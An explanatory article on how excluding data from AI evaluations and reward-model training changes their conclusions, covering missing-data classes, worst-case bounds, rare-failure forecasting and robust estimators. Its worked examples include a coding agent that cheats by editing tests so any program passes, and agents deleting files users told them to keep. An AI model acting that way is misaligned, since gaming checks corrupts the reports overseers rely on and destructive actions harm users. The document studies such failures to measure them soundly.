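# How much data can be excluded from an AI evaluation or a reward model before its conclusions fail

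## What is excluded, from what, and why

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a set of tasks, record what it does, and summarize the results as a number, usually a rate of success or failure. They often exclude some of the record before computing that number, because a server crashed halfway through, a task had a wrong answer key, the model declined to take part, or it found the answer on the internet. Developers may also exclude data when they train a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's comparisons of them, by dropping comparisons that look mislabelled. Excluding data can correct a measurement, but it can also produce a precise measurement of something else, and the final figure looks much the same either way.

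### One evaluation, five pass rates

Suppose a lab wants to know how often a coding agent (a model that can run commands and edit files by itself) repairs faulty software. It makes 1,000 runs, each one attempt at one task, and a script marks a run as a pass if the program passes its tests afterwards. In 60 runs, the environment (the simulated computer the agent works in) breaks before the script can mark anything. In 90, the agent refuses the task. In 50, it cheats by editing the tests so that any program would pass. The remaining 800 are ordinary runs, with 560 genuine repairs and 240 failed attempts.

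| What the laboratory does with the 200 awkward runs | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drops broken and refused runs, counts cheating as a pass | 610 / 850 | 71.8% |
| Drops all of them | 560 / 800 | 70.0% |
| Drops broken and cheated runs, counts refusals as failures | 560 / 890 | 62.9% |
| Drops broken runs only, counts refusals and cheating as failures | 560 / 940 | 59.6% |
| Drops nothing, counts everything except a genuine repair as a failure | 560 / 1,000 | 56.0% |

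The agent did the same things in every row. The highest and lowest figures differ by nearly 16 points, while the usual margin of sampling error on 1,000 runs is about 3 points either way.

The rows differ in their estimand, the quantity a measurement is meant to estimate. The 70% figure estimates how often the agent succeeds when the environment works and the agent makes an honest attempt. The 59.6% figure estimates how often someone with a working computer who hands over a task gets a real repair, which is probably closer to what a buyer would want to know. The rows also differ in their exclusion share, the fraction of the collected data that the analysis leaves out, which is 20% for the 70% figure and 6% for the 59.6% figure. A smaller exclusion share isn't automatically better, because the bottom row excludes nothing and therefore counts failures caused by the laboratory's own broken machines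 against the agent.

Evaluators do not agree on a convention for what to exclude. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, point out that a single accuracy score combines whether a response could be evaluated with whether its answer was correct. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), separates the two according to whether the failure was in the tested model's output or in the scoring. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a wrong answer, an answer in the wrong format and a refusal that the scoring code detects all stay in the denominator as zeros. A run is excluded if the scoring code itself fails, or if a grader model (a second model that marks the answers) gives no readable verdict. One right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict therefore give an accuracy of 1/2. If the error had occurred earlier,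 while the agent was still working, the evaluator could have chosen to score the unfinished work, and the accuracy would be 1/3 if that work was wrong.

Other benchmarks are stricter and count failed runs against the score. *InclusionMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, counts timeouts and runs that are still invalid after retries as failures. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed common language for describing benchmarks, counts a run with no valid output as zero in the average but records it as a blank, so that readers can tell a crash from a wrong answer.

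Cheating is harder to classify because a cheated run still produces a score. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the validity of the measurement. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators could discard the offending runs when violations are rare and automatically mark them as failures when violations are common. In the invented evaluation, discarding the runs gives a pass rate of 62.9%, and marking them as failures gives 59.6%. Discarding them assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks without cheating as it did on the rest. That would be generous if it cheats mainly where it is stuck.

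Even an evaluation that excludes nothing can leave unclear what it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, proposes a statistical model of benchmark results. As NIST's *New Report* explains, the model separates benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Deleting a task for any reason, such as a fault, changes the set of questions that benchmark accuracy covers. It distorts an estimate of generalized accuracy only if the deleted tasks were easier or harder than the ones that remain, or if they were never a fair sample of the wider universe.

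### Bad data and surprising data

Three statistical terms describe the data points that analysts are tempted to remove. Suppose the laboratory fits a simple model that predicts the chance of a pass from the difficulty of the task, with 0.95 for the easiest tasks and 0.05 for the hardest, and records a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The residual is the gap between an observation and what the fitted model predicts for it. A pass on one of the hardest tasks has a residual of 0.95, which makes it a candidate outlier, an observation far from the pattern of the rest. Contamination is the presence in a dataset of observations that do not come from the process under study. If that process is genuine repair, the 50 cheated runs are contamination. (AI researchers also use the word for test answers that leak to a model, a narrower sense.)

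Outliers and contaminated runs overlap less than one might hope. A cheated pass on an easy task has a residual of only 0.05, so a screen for large residuals would miss it. The same screen would exclude a genuine repair of a very hard program, which may be the most informative run in the set.

### Random and outcome-dependent exclusion

In a simpler version of the evaluation, the agent passes 600 of 1,000 runs, and the true pass rate is 60%. A power cut then erases 200 runs at random. On average, the pass rate among the remaining 800 is still 60%, but the 95% margin of error grows from about 3.0 percentage points to about 3.4. The laboratory can restore the lost precision with more runs.

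If the 200 lost runs were all failures, the remaining record would show 600 passes in 800 runs, or 75%. The exclusion share is 20%, as before, but the pass rate is now 15 points too high. More runs with the same pattern of loss would not reduce this error. With 100,000 runs, the laboratory would still report 75%, with a margin of about 0.3 points, when the true rate is 60%.

A short formula covers both cases. Let *p* be the true pass rate, *a* the chance that a pass stays in the analysis, *b* the chance that a failure stays in, and *k* the share of all runs that stay in. The expected error in the reported rate is

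error = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / *k*

In the power cut, *a* and *b* are both 0.8, and the error is zero. When half the failures are missing, *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.8, so the error is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.15. The error depends mostly on the difference between *a* and *b*, which a limit on the exclusion share alone does not control. For instance, Inspect lets an evaluator tolerate errors in up to 10% of runs before it declares an evaluation failed, but that setting limits only how many runs go missing, not which ones.

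Outcome-dependent exclusion is removal by a rule that is related, directly or indirectly, to the result being measured. Indirect cases are easy to miss because the rule can be applied without looking at a score. Suppose half of the 1,000 tasks are easy, with a pass rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 40%. Hard tasks use more memory, and 200 of the hard runs crash when they run out. Excluding those runs leaves 400 passes on 500 easy runs and 120 on 300 hard ones, for an overall pass rate of 65% instead of 60%. Retries can cause the same problem. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug affects only certain inputs, re-running the errored attempts gives those inputs extra chances at success. It advises evaluators to check whether retried runs have significantly different results from the others.

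Statisticians sort these situations by the reason for the loss. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, set out the usual classes for epidemiologists:

- Data are *missing completely at random* when the lost and the kept cases do not differ systematically, as in the power cut.
- They are *missing at random*, a confusing name, when observed variables explain any systematic difference. The memory crashes qualify if, among the hard tasks, they strike good and bad attempts alike. The laboratory can then take the rate within each difficulty class, 80% and 40%, weight the classes by their original sizes and recover 60%.
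- They are *missing not at random* when observed variables cannot explain the whole difference. If the agent uses most memory when it is floundering, the crashes remove the worst attempts at hard tasks, the 40% is itself too high, and no reweighting by difficulty repairs it.

Hughes and colleagues stress that the observed data alone are not enough to distinguish the last two classes. Doing so also requires knowing how the runs were lost.

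Their paper also explains that, contrary to a common belief, analyzing only the complete cases can be sound even when data are not missing completely at random. For most regression models, the estimates stay unbiased as long as the chance of a case being complete does not depend on the outcome once the model includes the right explanatory variables. This helps an evaluator who reports pass rates by difficulty, but not one who reports a single raw rate with no explanatory variables. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test*, a simulation study of diagnostic accuracy, gives a stricter rule that is safer for a raw rate. Under that rule, complete cases are reliable only when the rest are missing completely at random.

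### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Much of the data that AI developers exclude records a comparison instead of a pass or a failure. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which of them a person (or another model) preferred. The standard tool for turning such comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A has score *s* and B has score *t*, then

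P(A beats B) = σ(*s* − *t*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how public leaderboards use the formula. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, a user submits a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site gives each model one score, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The basic formula does not allow for ties, so Chatbot Arena counts each win or loss as two matches and each tie as one win and one loss. Dropping the ties instead would exclude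 data and change the estimand, because the scores would then describe only the comparisons in which the voter had a preference.

Reward models use the same formula, but a neural network replaces the list of scores by computing a score from a prompt and a response. The reward gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and σ(reward gap) is the probability that the model assigns to the label people gave. Training adjusts the network to make those probabilities high across all the pairs. A pair with a reward gap of 2 has a residual of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. A pair with a gap of −2, where the model favours the response that the annotator rejected, has a residual of 0.88. Under the usual training objective, which minimises the negative logarithm of the label's probability, the residual is also the size of the gradient with respect to the pair's own reward gap, so this gradient is largest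 for the labels that the model fits worst.

That gives developers a reason to remove badly fitting pairs, but doing so can bias the reward model, because the label is the outcome and a rule based on the reward gap necessarily depends on it. If 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 70 prefer A while 30 prefer B, the best-fitting reward gap in favour of A is ln(70/30), about 0.85, which predicts that 70% of people prefer A. If the developer deletes 15 of the 30 labels for B because they fit badly, the best-fitting gap rises to ln(70/15), about 1.54, and the prediction rises to 82%. This corrects the estimate if the 15 labels were misclicks, but if they were real preferences, the reward model now overstates how much people agree.

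### Three questions about tolerance

"How much data can go?" is ambiguous, and people who discuss it often slide between three different questions.

One question is how much bad data an estimator can withstand when that data is not excluded. Suppose the laboratory also logs the duration of each run, and a faulty clock corrupts one entry. That entry can shift the mean duration to any value, but the median stays within the range of the good entries until about half the entries are corrupt. Statisticians call the smallest fraction of corrupt data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far the breakdown point.

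If someone chose which data to remove so as to do the most damage, the amount needed to reverse a conclusion would depend on the conclusion. In the earlier example, an agent made 560 genuine repairs in 800 ordinary runs. Overturning the claim that it repairs more than half the programs would require deleting 320 of its successes, or 40% of its runs. But if a rival agent made 550 repairs in 800 runs of its own, deleting just 15 of the rival's failures, under 1% of the 1,600 runs, would overturn the claim that the first agent beats it. The group of a given size whose removal changes a result most is called the most influential set.

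*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) distinguishes sensitivity to removing data from resistance to bad data. Its method only removes points, never alters them, and checks whether the result can change enough to reverse the claim. The older theory of resistance to bad data concerns unlimited changes in the result. A dataset with no outliers or errors can therefore still support a fragile conclusion, because the claim holds by a small margin. Conventional standard errors do not capture this fragility.

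The remaining question is how much a particular removal rule has biased a particular result. This bias is the error in the formula above, and it depends on *a* − *b*. If the laboratory lost runs only to a power cut, the comparison between the two agents could be sound even though 15 well-chosen deletions would reverse it. Conversely, the reported repair rate could be 15 points too high even if the claim that the agent repairs more than half the programs holds under every check on the kept runs.

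The three questions also require different information. An analyst can work out a breakdown point from the estimator before collecting any data, and can search for the most influential set using only the runs in hand. To measure the bias of a removal rule, the analyst needs the excluded runs themselves or a reliable account of why they are missing. Broderick and colleagues warn that missing data in economics surveys "cannot safely be assumed random".

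## What excluded runs could hide in a failure rate

An evaluator can calculate how far the excluded runs could have moved the result, even if those runs are permanently lost and nobody knows why they are missing. Each run either contained a failure or did not, so the possible change is limited. This calculation matters most in safety testing, where a failure is something the developer hopes is rare, such as an agent deleting files that its user told it to leave alone. The usual claim in such tests is that the failure rate is below some threshold.

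### The worst case

Let *e* be the exclusion share and, from here on, let *p* be the failure rate among the runs that the evaluator kept. The kept runs contribute (1 − *e*)*p* to the failure rate over all runs. The excluded runs add nothing if none of them failed, and *e* if all of them did. The full rate therefore lies between

(1 − *e*)*p* and (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*

The gap between the lowest and highest possible failure rates equals the share of runs excluded. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of what data can establish without strong assumptions, traces these bounds to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski. His example was the chance that a homeless person has a home six months later, when researchers can find only some of the people they first interviewed. The survey proves that every rate between the bounds is consistent with the recorded cases, so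 no analysis of those cases can narrow the range without adding an assumption.

Suppose the evaluator claims that the full rate is below a threshold *t*. The excluded runs cannot overturn the claim if even the upper end of the range is below *t*. Rearranging (1 − *e*)*p* + *e* < *t* gives

*e* < (*t* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the worst-case tolerance, the largest share of cases that can be excluded without overturning the claim, even if every excluded case counts against it. When failures are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the tolerance is roughly the threshold minus the observed failure rate.

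The table applies both formulas to two evaluations of 1,000 runs, each with 20 runs excluded.

| | Rare failures | Common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 980 kept runs | 5 | 392 |
| Observed failure rate | 0.51% | 40% |
| Possible rate over all 1,000 runs | 0.5% to 2.5% | 39.2% to 41.2% |
| Claim | Below 1% | Below 50% |
| Worst-case tolerance | 0.49% (4 runs) | 16.7% (166 runs) |

When failures are rare, 20 excluded runs could contain four out of every five failures, and the claim would have held with no more than four exclusions. The same 20 exclusions hardly matter when failures are common, but a high failure rate alone doesn't make a claim safe. If the second evaluator had claimed a rate below 41%, the tolerance would be 1.7%, or 16 runs, and the 20 exclusions would be too many.

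For a claim that the failure rate is at least *t*, the worst case is that none of the excluded runs failed. The claim still holds in that case if the excluded share of all runs is no more than 1 − *t*/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate among the runs that were kept. A tester who observes a 40% failure rate and claims at least 30% could therefore exclude up to a quarter of the runs.

When two models are compared, the runs excluded from each evaluation add to the uncertainty about which model fails less often. If model A fails in 10% of its kept runs and model B in 14%, and each evaluation excludes 2% of runs, A's failure rate across all runs is at most 11.8% and B's is at least 13.7%, so A still fails less often. If each excludes 5%, A's rate could be as high as 14.5% and B's as low as 13.3%, so the ranking is no longer certain.

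An evaluator who uses the 10% error allowance in UK AISI's example for Inspect could record no failures and still be unable to rule out a failure rate of 10%.

### Bad records that nobody has flagged

A run that the evaluator kept but recorded wrongly is harder to account for than an excluded run, because it leaves no visible gap. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, derived bounds for this harder case, in which the analyst doesn't know which records are wrong, only that their share is at most some limit λ. Under *contaminated sampling*, the errors occur independently of the true values (a narrower use of "contaminated" than the general one), while under *corrupted sampling* they may depend on the true values in any way.

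An earlier draft, Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), gives bounds on the probability of an event. If *Q* is the recorded failure rate, the true rate lies between (*Q* − λ)/(1 − λ) and *Q*/(1 − λ) under contaminated sampling, and between *Q* − λ and *Q* + λ under corrupted sampling. Both ranges are cut off at 0 and 1.

Suppose an automated grader records failures in 5% of runs and mismarks at most 2% of runs. If its mistakes are unrelated to what the agent did, the true failure rate is between 3.1% and 5.1%, because the correctly marked runs are a fair sample of all runs and can't contain more failures than the grader recorded. If its mistakes can fall mainly on real failures, because subtle failures are harder to detect, the range is 3% to 7%. A claim that the true rate is below 6% is therefore guaranteed only if the mistakes are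 unrelated to what the agent did.

Horowitz and Manski applied the corrupted-sampling bounds to American household incomes for 1989. Up to 12.1% of households had not given complete answers, and the Census Bureau had filled the gaps with its own estimates, called imputed values. Its published figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000. Without any assumption about the missing incomes, the share could be between 39.4% and 63.6%, and the median income between about $22,000 and $37,300. The range for the share is 24.2 points wide because the published tables mix real and imputed answers. If every imputed record were flagged, an analyst could set those records aside and use the simpler bounds for missing data, which would be 12.1 points wide.

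### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A range of 39% to 64% around a published 51.5% may well seem too wide to be useful. Kline and Santos (2013) make this objection in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, arguing that worst-case bounds are "overly conservative" for most applied problems because they allow patterns of missing data that most researchers would find implausible. They also quote Horowitz and Manski's 2006 reply that conservative analysis establishes "a domain of consensus among researchers who may hold disparate beliefs".

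If a claim holds even in the worst case for the missing runs, nobody has to argue about them. But when it doesn't hold, worst-case bounds alone don't show how unusual the missing runs would have to be to overturn the claim, which is usually what people want to know.

Kline and Santos let a share *k* of the missing cases take any values, while the rest resemble the observed cases. Setting *k* to 0 assumes that the data are missing at random, and setting it to 1 gives the worst case. They apply this to wages, but it also works for a failure rate, where the upper bound becomes *p* + *ke*(1 − *p*). A claim then holds as long as *k* is below the worst-case tolerance divided by the actual exclusion share. For the rare failures in the table, that limit is 0.49% / 2%, or about a quarter.

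The claim of "below 1%" fails if five of the 20 excluded runs were failures. That would be a failure rate of 25%, compared with 0.51% among the kept runs. If a power cut had ended the excluded runs, a difference that large would be very hard to believe. It would be much less surprising if the agent's own commands had crashed the machine, since a destructive command could be both the failure and the reason the run is missing.

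Missing data can undermine one conclusion but not another drawn from similar data. In the US census data that Kline and Santos examined, weekly earnings were missing for about a quarter of the observations. The finding that the wage returns to schooling rose between 1980 and 1990 was relatively robust, except among the lowest earners for a given level of schooling. Conclusions about how those returns changed between 1990 and 2000 were very sensitive to whose earnings were missing.

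The keeping probabilities from the earlier error formula, *a* for a run without a failure and *b* for a run with one, give another way to describe the intermediate case. Among *N* runs with a true failure rate *q*, the kept failures number about *Nqb* and the kept non-failures about *N*(1 − *q*)*a*. Dividing one by the other gives

observed odds = true odds × (*b* / *a*)

where the odds are the number of failures per non-failure. For rare failures, odds and rates are nearly equal, so the observed rate is wrong by almost exactly the factor *b*/*a*. If the evaluator keeps failures half as often as other runs, the reported failure rate is about half the true one.

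The formula also helps explain why 20 exclusions do so much more harm when failures are rare. Excluding a small share of runs can remove most of the failures only if there are few of them. If all 20 excluded runs were failures, the evaluator with five recorded failures kept only 5 of 25 failures, and *b*/*a* is 0.2. The evaluator with 392 recorded failures kept 392 of 412, and *b*/*a* is 0.95.

### Several doubts at once

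Missing runs are rarely the only concern. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) starts from a conclusion and looks for the weakest assumptions that would still support it. When two assumptions are in doubt, these form a curve called the breakdown frontier. The conclusion holds for any combination of departures from the assumptions that falls below the curve, in what the paper calls the robust region. Beyond the curve, the evidence is inconclusive, though the conclusion may still be true.

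In the rare-failure example, the evaluator might doubt both the 20 excluded runs and the grader. Let *r* be the failure rate among the excluded runs, and *m* the share of the 975 runs marked safe that in fact contained a failure. The evaluation already has five failures, so "below 1%" leaves room for fewer than five more:

20*r* + 975*m* < 5

If the grader is perfect, the failure rate among the excluded runs, *r*, can approach 25%. If none of the excluded runs failed, the grader's error rate, *m*, can approach 0.51%, but if two of them failed, *m* has to stay below 0.31%. One percentage point of grader error weakens the claim almost 49 times as much as one percentage point of failures among the excluded runs, so arguing over the 20 missing runs without checking the grader is probably a poor use of an evaluator's time.

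Masten and Poirier applied the method to the effect of child soldiering on later wages. Weak enough conclusions still held under violations of both assumptions at once, while some stronger ones depended on treating recruitment as if it were random. They note that the complaint about wide bounds does not apply, because the method reports how far the assumptions can be relaxed rather than a wide interval for the answer. The method extends a breakdown point that Horowitz and Manski defined for a single assumption, and the worst-case tolerance is a similar one-dimensional limit.

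### Evidence about the excluded runs

The most direct way to narrow the bounds is to find out what happened in some of the excluded runs. Suppose the evaluator finds in the logs that 12 of the 20 machines crashed before the agent took its first action. If nothing about the tasks caused those crashes, the evaluator can treat the 12 runs as a random loss and work with 988. The other eight excluded runs could all be failures, so the rate could be as high as 13/988, or 1.3%. If reviewers then read partial transcripts of five of the eight and establish that none contained a failure, the maximum falls to 8/988, or 0.8%, and the claim of "below 1%" holds again. UK AISI's Inspect software can help because it keeps the recorded reason and explanation along with the blank score when a scorer cannot reach a verdict.

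Reading every excluded run takes a lot of work in a large evaluation. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) deals with the same problem in randomized experiments. In double sampling, researchers draw a random sample of the missing cases and try intensively to recover their outcomes. They then apply worst-case bounds only to the cases whose outcomes they still can't recover.

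For example, an evaluator does 10,000 runs, excludes 1,000, and finds a 1% failure rate among the rest. The failure rate across all 10,000 runs could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. The evaluator then investigates a random sample of 200 excluded runs, finds 4 failures and 186 non-failures, and can't classify the other 10. The sample's failure rate is therefore between 2% and 7%, which narrows the overall rate to between 1.1% and 1.6%, before allowing for sampling error.

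Kline and Santos used tax records to look up the earnings of people who had not given valid answers in a 1973 US survey. Within demographic groups, very high and very low earners were the most likely to be missing, so the usual assumption that such data are missing at random was wrong.

### Sampling error is a separate problem

The ranges so far describe only the runs the evaluator made. A claim about future runs also has to allow for chance variation in the sample. Five failures in 980 runs give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 1.07%, so the data would not quite support a claim of "below 1%" for future runs even if no runs had been excluded.

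Adding runs reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from excluded runs if the same share is excluded. With ten times as many runs and the same proportions (50 failures in 9,800 kept runs, and 200 excluded), the upper limit from sampling error falls to about 0.65%, but the worst-case range is still 0.5% to 2.5%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* notes that narrowing such a range takes better data, for instance data with fewer gaps.

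Safety evaluators often observe no failures. If the true failure rate is π, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit on π is the rate at which this chance equals a chosen level α. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* gives this limit as 1 − α^(1/*n*). When α is 5%, the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An evaluator therefore needs 299 runs without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 980 such runs support an upper limit of about 0.3%.

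*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that detecting no adverse events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for them. *Missing data as data* gives an example that also applies to exclusions. If 99% of a city's residents respond to a survey and report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but if only 10% respond and report none, it could be common. In an AI evaluation with 980 runs without a failure and 20 excluded runs, the upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate assumes that the excluded runs would have been like the rest. If all 20 were failures, the upper limit is about 2.9%, including sampling error.

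### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A company that handles billions of queries has to worry about failures too rare to appear even once in any practical test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict them by extrapolation. It starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability tends to rise as the number of queries grows.

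The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *P* of every query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log *P*), which rises with *P*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to deployment, such as 1 in 100,000.

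The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three standard distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight far enough into the tail.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that tried to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test set, was too low 72% of the time. The ordinary queries that make up most of a test set evidently don't predict the worst ones well.

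An outlier rule would delete the observations that the forecast needs. Suppose, in an idealized case, that the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 0.1%, the line fits perfectly, and −log *P* for the worst query shrinks tenfold whenever the number of queries grows 10,000-fold. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then about 11%. If an analyst deletes the single highest query as an outlier and refits the line to the next ten, the forecast drops to about 3.5%. Deleting the ten highest, 1% of the test set, lowers it to 0.014%, which is below the 0.1% the analyst had already observed. The analyst would see little sign of the problem in the average elicitation probability, which was tiny before and after the deletions.

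Bhattacharya and Beirlant (2019), in *Outlier detection and a tail-adjusted boxplot based on extreme value theory*, stress that whether an extreme observation is an outlier depends strongly on the tail of the distribution it comes from. A rule calibrated on the bulk of the queries therefore can't determine whether an extreme value is an outlier. Dell’Aquila and Embrechts (2006), in *Extremes and robustness*, still think robust methods can give a skilled analyst additional information in extreme value analysis.

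Some exclusions are legitimate even here. Jones and colleagues removed every query that already contained the key word of the dangerous answer. Those queries may well have been among the most effective, but the researchers wanted to estimate only the risk from people who don't yet know the answer.

The forecasts have limits that no exclusion policy can fix. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries, which adaptive attackers may make false, and they acknowledge that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. Keeping a query can distort the forecast, just as excluding one can. If the top query in the idealized case scored 0.1% only because the grader misread harmless replies, keeping it would inflate the forecast from 3.5% to 11%. Reviewers would have to read the responses to catch this error, because harmful replies could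 produce the same score.

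## How much bad data an estimator can withstand

Instead of deleting suspect records, an analyst can keep every record and use an estimator that a few bad ones cannot move far. The breakdown point measures this resistance. Statisticians developed it for quantities with no upper limit, such as a logged duration, and it needs some adapting for failure rates and reward models.

### Ten incomes

Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, uses the natural logarithms of ten people's annual incomes in dollars:

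9.52, 9.68, 9.91, 9.92, 9.96, 9.99, 10.08, 10.16, 10.47, 15.21

The last of the ten people earns about $4 million, and the others earn between about $14,000 and $35,000. The mean of the natural logs of the ten incomes is 10.49, which is higher than the log income of any of the other nine people. The median is 9.98, and without the high earner it would be 9.96.

Suppose a faulty program then overwrites some entries with 1,000, starting with the lowest entry. The trimmed mean in the table drops the two lowest and two highest values and averages the other six.

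| Entries overwritten | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.49 | 10.00 | 9.98 |
| 1 | 109.5 | 10.10 | 10.04 |
| 2 | 208.6 | 10.98 | 10.12 |
| 3 | 307.6 | 176.0 | 10.32 |
| 4 | 406.6 | 341.0 | 12.84 |
| 5 | 505.6 | 506.0 | 507.6 |

One bad entry ruins the mean, three ruin this trimmed mean, and five ruin the median. If the program wrote a million instead of 1,000, the ruined figures would grow and the others would not change.

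The breakdown point is the smallest share of entries whose replacement can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For an estimator *T* and a sample *X* of *n* observations, it is

ε\* = *m* / *n*, for the smallest *m* at which |*T*(*X*′) − *T*(*X*)| has no upper limit

where *X*′ can be any sample that differs from *X* in at most *m* observations. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave this finite-sample definition in 1983. In the example, it gives 1/10 for the mean, 3/10 for the trimmed mean and 5/10 for the median. In large samples, the mean's breakdown point approaches zero and the median's approaches 50%, while a trimmed mean that drops a quarter of the data at each end approaches 25%. Some authors, including Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, instead count the largest share that an estimator can survive, which would be 4/10 for this median.

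Frank Hampel had introduced the concept in a more general form in his 1968 doctoral thesis. He already had a way to approximate the effect of a very small amount of contamination, and he wanted to know how far he could trust it. His breakdown point is the smallest distance from the assumed distribution at which the estimate can become arbitrarily wrong. The distance allows for gross errors in a few observations as well as small errors in many, such as rounding. In his comment on *Breakdown and Groups*, by Davies and Gather (2005), Hampel adds the rule of thumb that the approximation tends to be very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and remains usable somewhat beyond half of it.

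### Why the limit is 50%

No translation-equivariant location estimator has a breakdown point higher than the median's 50%. A location estimator estimates where the centre of the data lies, and it is translation equivariant if adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all translation equivariant.

The proof makes two altered samples from the ten incomes. Sample A adds a constant *c* to the first five numbers, and sample B subtracts *c* from the other five. Sample A is then sample B with *c* added to every number, so their estimates must differ by exactly *c*. Each sample differs from the original in five entries. If changing five entries could move the estimate by at most some amount *M*, the two estimates could differ by at most 2*M*, which is impossible once *c* is larger than 2*M*. Leroy and Rousseeuw (1985),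 in *A Multiple Regression Technique for Detecting Outliers*, give the intuition that with more than half the data bad, nobody can tell the good observations from the bad ones.

Without equivariance, the limit does not hold. If an evaluator knows that every run stops within 60 minutes, they can restrict an estimate of the typical duration to between 0 and 60 minutes, and no amount of bad data will push it outside that range. An estimator that always returns zero also has a breakdown point of 100%. Davies and Gather write that they know of no proof of a limit below 100% for reasonable estimators that does not rely on equivariance. In another comment on their paper, the statistician Xuming He says that when someone claims a breakdown point of 100%, he suspects they are misusing the idea.

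### Reducing an observation's influence

Huber's estimator limits how hard any one observation can pull on the estimate. In an ordinary mean, each observation pulls in proportion to its residual, and the mean is the value at which the pulls cancel. Huber's estimator treats small residuals the same way, but every observation beyond a cutoff pulls with the same fixed strength. With a cutoff of 0.23, the estimate for the ten incomes is 10.00. The incomes at 10.47 and 15.21 each pull upwards with a strength of 0.23, and the two lowest incomes cancel this by each pulling downwards with the same strength. Changing 15.21 to 1,000 would not change the estimate. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, gives a breakdown point of 1/2 for location estimators of this type.

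This is not enough in regression, which fits a line or surface to several variables. An observation with an extreme input can pull the line so close to itself that its residual becomes small. One bad point can make least squares regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, break down. According to Leroy and Rousseeuw, earlier attempts to replace the square with a function that grows more slowly had not produced a high breakdown point either.

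*Least median of squares* chooses the line that minimizes the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum. Leroy and Rousseeuw illustrate it with the numbers 21, 23, 25, 26, 26 and 299, whose mean is 70. With no input variables, the method finds the shortest interval that contains four of the six numbers, which is 23 to 26, and returns its midpoint, 24.5. *Least trimmed squares* minimizes the sum of only the smallest squared residuals. If it uses four of the six, it selects 23, 25, 26 and 26 and returns their mean, 25. Vandev and Neykov study the breakdown points of both methods.

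Least trimmed squares selects the observations to exclude and fits the model at the same time. Fitting all the data first and then deleting the observations with the largest residuals is riskier, because the bad observations have already distorted the fit. Leroy and Rousseeuw show this with 21 observations from a plant that turns ammonia into nitric acid. They treat an observation as an outlier if its residual is more than 2.5 times the estimated spread. No observation meets that standard after a least squares fit, but five do after a least median of squares fit, including the four that most earlier analysts had identified. Repeated trimming, which alternates between fitting and deleting, is meant to reach a similar result with less computation.

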